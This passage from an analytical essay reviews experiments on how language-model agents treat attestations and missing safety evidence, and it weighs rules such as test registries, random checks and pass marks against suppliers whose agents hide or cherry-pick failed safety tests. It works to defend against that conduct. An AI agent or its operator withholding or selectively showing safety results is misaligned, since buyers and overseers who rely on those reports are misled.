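| Grok 4 | 0.20 | 0.41 | 0.60 | 0.00 |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.45 | 0.01 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 0.32 | 0.44 | 0.36 | 0.11 |
| Grok 3 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.06 |
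| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.19 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o | 0.63 | 0.75 | 0.22 | 0.01 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.29 | 0.57 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| Average | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.47 | 0.09 |

On average, a bare claim that anyone could have written raised disclosure by 0.14, and a passing attestation added only 0.02. But the models reacted very differently. The claim had little effect on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which disclosed far more once it had an attestation. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash disclosed much less after a passing attestation than after a bare claim, and in more than half of those runs they disclosed nothing. The paper doesn't explain why, but the instruction to run a check may have made some models more cautious. All ten models disclosed less after a failing attestation than after a bare claim.

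The attestation concerned the environment in which the agent was supposedly running, not the safety of the agent it was talking to. The researchers also simulated the attestation without a TEE, using a tool that returned a prepared answer. Models might treat evidence about the other agent differently.

The experiment didn't test how the models respond to silence either, because no one withheld an attestation they had. In the bare-claim case, the prompt said that no tools were available, so the missing proof was no reason for suspicion. The models' strong reaction to failing attestations doesn't help the manufacturer much, because an unsafe supplier will send a bare claim instead of a failed result, and several of these models gave bare claims considerable weight.

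The same researchers had earlier asked language models to play Diplomacy, a board game in which players negotiate alliances. Some of the models could negotiate under a promise of secrecy. These models formed fewer and weaker alliances than those without it, possibly because they didn't recognize that they could speak freely.

### Visible evidence and past behavior

Models seem better at weighing evidence they can see. In *Using Cognitive Models to Improve Language Model Simulation of Human Persuasion Games* (June 2026), Cheng, Shen and colleagues had six models act as the court in historical criminal trials. The models included GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. A script presented the prosecution's evidence in three stages. Without special instructions, the large models' beliefs roughly followed Bayes' rule, while the small models' were less consistent.

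The script always presented all of the evidence eventually, so the models never had to interpret withheld evidence. Cheng and colleagues found that large models, but not small ones, could approximately follow a different rule for changing their beliefs if the prompt stated it as an equation. A large model might therefore follow an operator's rule for missing evidence, such as "treat a missing result as a failure", but the study didn't test one.

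Agents that remember past dealings may also become less careful about missing evidence. In *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, June 2026), teams of four agents played a game in which each agent knew one part of a password. An agent could spend a coin to check another part, and entering a wrong password killed the agent. Three of the agents ran on the model under test, and the fourth followed a script.

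When the scripted teammate was always right, four of the six models (GPT-5.1, Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro) made roughly 60 to 85 percent fewer checks with memory than without it. GPT-5.1 went from 2.8 checks a game to 0.4. GPT-5.4 mini reduced its checks less, and Gemini 2.5 Flash barely changed. When the teammate made two mistakes after three good games, checking only partly recovered. Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 2.5 checks a game in that case, compared with 1.3 when the teammate never failed and 4.9 without memory. Each of these conditions with memory had only five to ten runs.

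The agents were teammates with a common goal, and none withheld evidence. If purchasing agents behave similarly, a supplier with a good record could stop renewing its attestations without attracting much attention. In the stock market, investors are more suspicious of a company's silence if it has made a forecast before. A purchasing agent that checks trusted suppliers less would miss this signal.

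### Reasoning about the other side's motives

Unraveling also requires the receiver to consider why a sender would stay silent. Erlei and Meub (2026), in *LLM-Agent Interactions on Markets with Information Asymmetries*, found GPT-5.1 agents weak at a similar task. The agents traded expert services such as repairs, where customers can't judge what they need. Agents acting as customers focused mainly on price and gave little weight to the incentives implied by the seller's profit margin. Letting customers verify the service or sellers build a reputation had much less consistent effects than in experiments with people.

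*Used Car Salesbots?* (2026) provides similar evidence from bargaining experiments. Agents without private information stayed close to their initial beliefs, and informed agents didn't exploit their advantage the way game theory predicts they would. A receiver that stays close to its initial beliefs will probably treat a silent supplier as average. But a supplier's agent that doesn't exploit its advantage may disclose a bad result it could have profited from hiding, at least until its developer trains it to bargain harder.

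*Toward Explanatory Equilibrium* (2026) comes close to testing disclosure directly. Its agents exchanged partly checkable explanations of their decisions, subject to random audits, and agents that explained themselves succeeded where silent ones failed. However, the explanations covered an agent's reasoning rather than independent evidence about its safety.

*Who Should Know What?* (November 2026) tested newer models with different amounts of information about each other. In a trading game, full disclosure reduced GPT-6 Sol's gains but increased those of GPT-6 Luna, Claude Sonnet 5 and Grok 4.3. In a bargaining game, full disclosure led Grok 4.7 and GPT-5.1 to propose more balanced deals but reach less balanced ones. The study varied what agents knew, so it doesn't show what they would choose to disclose or how they would interpret a refusal to disclose. But if two models from the same company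 can respond to the same information in opposite ways, a manufacturer that upgrades its purchasing agent should test how the new model treats a supplier that discloses no evidence.

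## Which rules stop unsafe agents from passing?

The manufacturer and its industry can constrain the purchasing agent with rules that don't depend on its model's judgment, whichever model it runs on. Each rule addresses a different failure and has its own drawback.

| Rule | What it stops | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Refuse agents that show nothing | Withholding | Safe agents without a test lose access |
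| Publish a list of tested agents | Hiding among the untested | Operators have less reason to test |
| Log every test before it runs | Cherry-picking | Developers expose their failed attempts |
| Let the receiver choose what to check | Cherry-picking, false claims | Each new check takes time and money |
| Make disclosure compulsory | Withholding | Less testing, if testing stays optional |
| Set a minimum pass mark | Tests that are too easy | Middling agents can prove nothing |
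| Change who selects and pays laboratories | Lenient or empty certificates | Somebody has to run a central scheme |

### Refusing silent agents

A few lines of ordinary code can refuse every agent that shows no result, and they are more dependable than guidance in a model's prompt. Keeping to the rule is harder for the manufacturer when it is losing good deals.

Suppose 900 of 1,000 supplier agents are safe, and laboratories have tested half of the safe agents and half of the unsafe ones. A safe deal is worth 1 and an unsafe one loses 2.33, so the purchasing agent needs at least a 70 percent chance that a supplier is safe. If it accepts agents that disclose no result, all 1,000 get in and the total value is 900 − 233 = 667. If it refuses them, only the 450 safe agents with a result get in, for a total of 450. The manufacturer is therefore tempted to accept silent agents even after saying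 it will refuse them, and suppliers know this.

But refusal also gives the operators of safe agents a reason to get tested. If they all do, the manufacturer earns 900. It breaks even on the rule once about 74 percent of safe agents hold a result. At that level, refusing silent agents also becomes credible without any commitment. A manufacturer that can keep refusing them until then gains, provided that its business is worth the price of a test to operators. Until then, safe but untested agents are turned away, and those whose operators can't afford a test are turned away longest.

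Commitment helps here because it changes who gets tested, but it may add nothing when agents already have all the evidence they will ever have. *Evidence Games* (Hart, Kremer and Perry, 2016) illustrates this with a dean who wants to pay a professor what he is worth. Half of all professors have no evidence and are worth 60 on average. A quarter have good evidence and are worth 90, and a quarter have bad evidence and are worth 30. Without commitment, professors with good evidence show it and get 90. The others show nothing and get 50, their average value.

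If the dean commits to paying 30 to anyone who shows no evidence, that salary is right for professors hiding bad evidence but 30 too low for the larger group that has none. If the dean's loss is the square of the error in salary, the commitment raises the average loss from 150 to 450. The dean could instead try to get professors to reveal bad evidence, but would have to pay them at least as much as those who show nothing, even though they are worth less than professors with no evidence. The best the dean can do is pay both groups 50, which is also what happens without commitment.

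Hart and colleagues prove that the best policy with commitment gives the same result as equilibrium without it under these conditions:

- A sender can't fake evidence. It can show everything it has, or imitate any type that has only part of that evidence.
- Every type wants the highest reward it can get.
- The receiver chooses the reward from a continuous scale. Whatever it believes, its payoff rises up to one best reward and falls beyond it.
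- Truth has a slight advantage. A sender that would do equally well either way shows everything, and the receiver takes an unexpected message at face value.

Examples show that the result can fail if any of these conditions is missing. The theorem doesn't cover operators that choose whether to test, because it assumes that senders already have their evidence.

Yes-or-no access violates the third condition. In an example from *Equilibrium Refinement in Finite Evidence Games* (Jiang, 2020), an aircraft maker asks a regulator to approve a design that is equally likely to be good or bad. Two thirds of bad designs leave evidence, such as failures in test flights, and good designs leave none. The regulator's payoff is 1 for approving a good design and -2 for approving a bad one. If makers disclosed every failure, a silent maker's design would have a 75 percent chance of being good, and the regulator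 would approve it. But makers with failures would then stay silent too, the chance would drop to 50 percent, and the regulator would refuse. In every equilibrium, the regulator refuses all designs, including the good ones.

The kind of equilibrium Hart and colleagues rely on doesn't exist in this game. A maker that expects refusal whether or not it discloses its failures would disclose them, which would make silence a sign of safety again. The good designs lose out because the only possible evidence is of failure. Refusing silent agents makes more sense where a safe agent can obtain a positive result.

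Commitment can still move a market from one equilibrium to another, such as from universal silence to disclosure. It may also help when some senders dislike deceiving. *Evidence Games* (Osun and Ozbay, 2021) tested the theorem in a simple laboratory game and found that commitment did have value. According to a summary of the experiment, senders who are averse to lying may show bad evidence even if it lowers their reward, and a receiver that commits in advance can design its rewards with these senders in mind. Receivers with commitment judged senders more accurately, and senders earned more overall. A manufacturer could promise limited access to suppliers that admit a failed test, though this would help only if some developers build their agents to be candid.

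### Registries and test logs

A public registry of tested agents makes it harder for an agent with a bad result to pass as untested, even if the registry doesn't contain results. In the market of 1,000 agents, it would list 450 safe agents and 50 unsafe ones. The safe ones show their results. The purchasing agent refuses the other 50 because it knows they are hiding bad results, but it still admits the 500 unlisted agents because 90 percent of them are safe. The number of unsafe agents with access falls from 100 to 50, and no safe agent loses access.

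However, operators will adapt. DeMarzo and colleagues show that if buyers could always see which test a seller took, even when it disclosed no result, no test would raise the seller's expected price, so a seller that had to pay anything for testing would prefer not to test. In the example, a safe agent gets in without a test, and an operator that suspects a problem has a strong reason to stay off the list. The registry therefore needs a companion rule that penalizes being unlisted, such as refusing unlisted agents.

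Cherry-picking calls for a fuller record, in which laboratories enter each test before they run it:

1. The laboratory records the operator's legal name, a hash of the agent's software, the name of the test and the date. It can't delete the entry later.
2. It runs the test and adds the result.
3. When a supplier shows a pass, the purchasing agent looks up how many tests that operator has entered, and counts any entry without a result as a failure.

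Laboratories need to log each test before running it, because otherwise they could leave out the tests that went badly. The operator's legal name matters because an operator can give its agent a new digital identity for about a dollar. Decoy hashes would defeat the purpose of these rules because they disguise the number of results in a credential.

A pass on the only registered attempt is still good evidence if the operator tested its agent privately first, unless it used those tests to tune the agent to the questions. Passing a private test by luck doesn't make the agent more likely to pass the registered one. A log can therefore exempt in-house tests, which also spares developers from publishing every failure during development.

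Raskar and colleagues argue that without a transparent log that nobody can rewrite, no one can prove compliance or assign blame when agents misbehave across borders. Their proposed agent index stores at most 120 bytes per agent, mostly pointers to information kept elsewhere, so the test log would have to be stored separately.

A complete log is useless if operators can enter tests that their agents can't fail. In *Endogenous Persuasion with Costly Verification*, Felgenhauer (2017) models a sender that designs its own experiments and a receiver that must spend resources to check a design. Communication breaks down if every outcome is public and the sender may use any design, but persuasion is possible when the sender can hide bad outcomes. A log should therefore accept only tests whose design an independent body has already examined.

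### What happened when medicine registered its trials

Cherry-picking has also been a problem in medicine. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner et al., 2008) examined 74 trials drug companies had registered with the US Food and Drug Administration. The agency considered 38 positive, and journals published 37 of those. Of the other 36 trials, 22 were never published, 11 were published in a form that made them look positive, and only 3 were published in line with the agency's judgment.

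In 2005, leading medical journals began refusing to publish trials that researchers hadn't registered before enrolling the first patient. A 2007 US law also required the results of many trials to be posted on a public website, usually within a year of completion.

Registration may have made a large difference to published results. Kaplan and Irvin, in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased over Time* (2015), examined large, publicly funded trials of treatments to prevent heart disease. A significant benefit was reported in 17 of 30 trials before 2000, when registration was not yet the norm, and in 2 of 25 afterward. Other things changed over the same period, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

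Compliance with the duty to post results was much weaker. DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre's *Compliance with Legal Requirement to Report Clinical Trial Results on ClinicalTrials.gov* (2020) found that only 41 percent of 4,209 trials had reported results on time and 64 percent had reported them at all. The law allowed heavy fines, but regulators had not imposed any.

Journals could enforce their rule by turning researchers away, while the reporting rule relied on a regulator that did not act. Purchasing agents could enforce a test log by checking it before every deal and refusing suppliers whose logs have unexplained gaps. They would have to allow time for results to arrive, or they would punish safe agents for a laboratory's delays.

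### Letting the receiver choose what to check

The purchasing agent may be able to verify only a small part of what a supplier tells it. *On Optimal Rules of Persuasion* (Glazer and Rubinstein, 2004) works out how a listener should use a single check.

Suppose an agent may have any of three safeguards: a leak filter, a filter for planted instructions, and a limit on which tools it can use. All eight combinations are equally likely. The purchasing agent's goal is to admit agents with at least two safeguards, but it has time to check only one safeguard per agent.

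| Rule for admission | Wrong decisions among the eight combinations |
|---|---|
| The supplier shows any safeguard it likes | 3 |
| The supplier shows one of the two filters | 2 |
| The supplier names two safeguards and the purchasing agent checks one of them at random | 1.5 |

Under the last rule, an agent with two or three safeguards always gets in. An agent with only one has to claim a second one that it lacks, so the check catches it half the time. Glazer and Rubinstein prove that no rule does better. The rule is also credible even if the purchasing agent doesn't commit to it in advance. An agent that passes the check has a 73 percent chance of having at least two safeguards, so the purchasing agent is right to admit it if both kinds of mistake are equally bad.

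A random check isn't always necessary. Suppose an agent has two scores, each equally likely to be anything between 0 and 1, and the purchasing agent wants their sum to be at least 1. If the purchasing agent always checks the same score and requires 0.5, it is wrong a quarter of the time. If it lets the supplier choose which score to show, but requires two thirds to make up for that freedom, it is wrong only a sixth of the time, the lowest error rate possible.

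*Communication with Partially Verifiable Information* (Burdea, Montero and Sefton, 2023) tested these ideas with 540 participants. The sender saw two cards numbered from 1 to 9 and made a claim about both. In some sessions the receiver saw neither card, and in others either the sender or the receiver chose one to reveal. The receiver then decided whether to accept, and earned a point for accepting a good hand or rejecting a bad one. The table shows how often receivers decided correctly.

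| What counts as a good hand | No card revealed | Sender chooses | Receiver chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of 11 or more | 52% | 77% | 78% |
| Sum of 9 or more | 64% | 83% | 87% |

Seeing a card helped receivers a great deal, but choosing it themselves made no significant difference overall. Who chose the card did affect which bad hands receivers accepted. In the sessions with a threshold of 11, they accepted 68 percent of bad hands that included a high card (7 or more) when the sender chose, compared with 44 percent when they chose themselves. For bad hands without a high card, the figures were 14 and 23 percent. An unsafe agent with one excellent result should therefore want to choose which result is checked.

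With only two cards, receivers could adjust for the sender's choice fairly easily. Control probably matters more when the supplier has dozens of results, because the students who saw the best of fifty balls learned very little from it.

If a credential contains several hidden results, the purchasing agent could easily make this kind of check by choosing one at random that the supplier must open. An agent that failed four of five tests would be caught 80 percent of the time. If the result would expose an exploitable weakness, the supplier might insist on conditional disclosure. Fresh tests take longer, and a supplier will accept them only if the deal is worth the delay.

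### Making disclosure compulsory

Requiring operators to disclose their safety test results is the most direct way to stop them from withholding bad ones. In the food market, for example, mandatory nutrition labels reduced sales of the fattiest salad dressings. But operators that can't hide a bad result have less reason to test, so a disclosure requirement works best when testing is also required.

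A duty to disclose does little to prevent cherry-picking, and Farina and colleagues doubt that a regulator could enforce a direct ban on selecting favorable evidence. The regulator would need to audit how the sender chose its evidence, or show statistically that the sender's reports are too good to be luck. Suppose outsiders find that an agent passes a test half the time, while its developer reports ten passes in a row. That would happen by luck about once in a thousand attempts, so the report would be strong evidence of selection, although someone would have to pay for the outside tests.

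Compulsory disclosure can also change behavior for the worse. Farina and colleagues cite research showing that public report cards for heart surgery led providers to avoid high-risk patients and left sicker patients worse off. Developers could likewise narrow what their agents attempt in order to protect a published score.

Two prominent sets of AI disclosure rules barely apply to the supplier's agent. California's SB 53, as enacted in 2025, covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. When the largest of these developers release a new model, they must publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments and say how far outside evaluators took part. The law defines catastrophic risk in terms of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. An agent that leaks a manufacturer's drawings would rarely cause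 harm on that scale.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, also from 2025, is voluntary, though signing it helps companies show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter applies to providers of the most capable models, who report their evaluations to the EU's AI Office and publish summaries only where necessary. A company that builds a sales agent on somebody else's model is normally outside both sets of rules. The rules may lead to better evidence about the underlying model, but they don't provide the purchasing agent with a signed result for the sales agent itself.

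Even a wider mandate would need to specify what a disclosure must contain to be usable. Chaudhury proposes a disclosure standard meant to correct the faults that made most of the audited claims impossible to check.

### Pass marks and test design

If operators can choose their test, they may choose one that is too easy. DeMarzo and colleagues find that sellers choose the test that results in the lowest price for a seller who discloses no result. Suppose buyers expect every seller to take test A, but sellers who stay silent after test B are worth less than those who stay silent after A. A seller can secretly take B, disclose any good result, and otherwise stay silent and receive the higher price based on A. Sellers therefore keep switching until no available test has a lower price for silence.

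This favors simple pass/fail tests. When half of the agents have an exact score, spread evenly from 0 to 1, those scoring below 0.41 hide it, and the purchasing agent values a silent agent at 0.41. A test that reports only whether the score is above 0.41 leaves the same agents silent, and operators do as well with it as with exact scores. They will prefer the test if it is cheaper or more reliable. The purchasing agent then treats every agent that passes as if it scored 0.71, even one that scored 0.42.

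A regulator or industry body can improve on this by raising the pass mark. An agent that barely passes is closer in safety to the silent group than to the average agent that passes, so grouping it with the silent agents makes the certificate more informative. In this example, the most informative pass mark is 0.62, where the certificate accounts for about a quarter more of the variation in safety than at 0.41. The estimated safety of agents between the two marks drops from 0.71 to 0.43 because they can no longer earn the certificate. DeMarzo and colleagues add that when testing costs differ between operators, a higher standard also saves money because fewer operators pay for certification.

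The choice of test can itself be informative. In an extension of the model, sellers that privately expect a good result choose harder tests to set themselves apart. A purchasing agent that recognizes several tests should therefore give extra credit for passing a harder one.

Certificates can also combine results with safeguards. Camboni and Carnehl study tests that measure both what an agent puts in and the result it gets. Their best pass/fail design accepts either a high result alone or a lower result with enough input. The supplier could therefore pass with either a very high safety score or a moderate one plus hardware proof that an approved guardrail is running. Both routes need a minimum result, because a guardrail can run correctly and still miss nearly half of unsafe content.

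### Who selects and pays the laboratory

A laboratory that sells certificates may profit by revealing very little. DeMarzo and colleagues summarize Alessandro Lizzeri's 1999 result, in which a monopoly certifier charges for a test that gives the market no information.

Suppose operators know their agents' scores, which are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the purchasing agent assumes that any agent without a certificate scores 0. If the laboratory offers every agent the same certificate regardless of score, a certified agent is worth 0.5 on average, so every operator will pay up to 0.5 to avoid having its agent treated as a 0. If the laboratory reveals exact scores instead, its most profitable fee is also 0.5, but only operators of the better half of agents will pay it, so the laboratory earns 0.25 per agent in the market instead of 0.5. Skepticism about missing certificates makes the empty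 certificate profitable, so a manufacturer that refuses uncertified agents also has to check what a certificate requires.

Lizzeri found that competition between certifiers can lead to full disclosure. But competition also lets suppliers shop for ratings by visiting several laboratories and showing only the best result. Skreta and Veldkamp showed in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009) that shopping can inflate published ratings even if every rating agency is honest. Ratings differ more for complex assets, so issuers of those assets gain more by shopping. AI agents are complex enough for honest laboratories to disagree often. One laboratory's log wouldn't show a supplier's visits to the others, so all the laboratories that a purchasing agent accepts should share a log.

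Laboratories may also skew their results to keep customers. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues tested a remedy in the Indian state of Gujarat (*Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, 2013). Factories there normally chose and paid the auditors who measured their pollution, and many auditors reported readings just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher. In the experiment, auditors received their pay from a central pool, worked at randomly assigned factories, and had some of their measurements repeated by independent teams. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories reduced their pollution.

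Manufacturers could set up a similar pool for agent tests, funded by a fee on every supplier that wants access. Each manufacturer would prefer that the others pay for the repeat tests, since it could rely on the resulting certificates either way.
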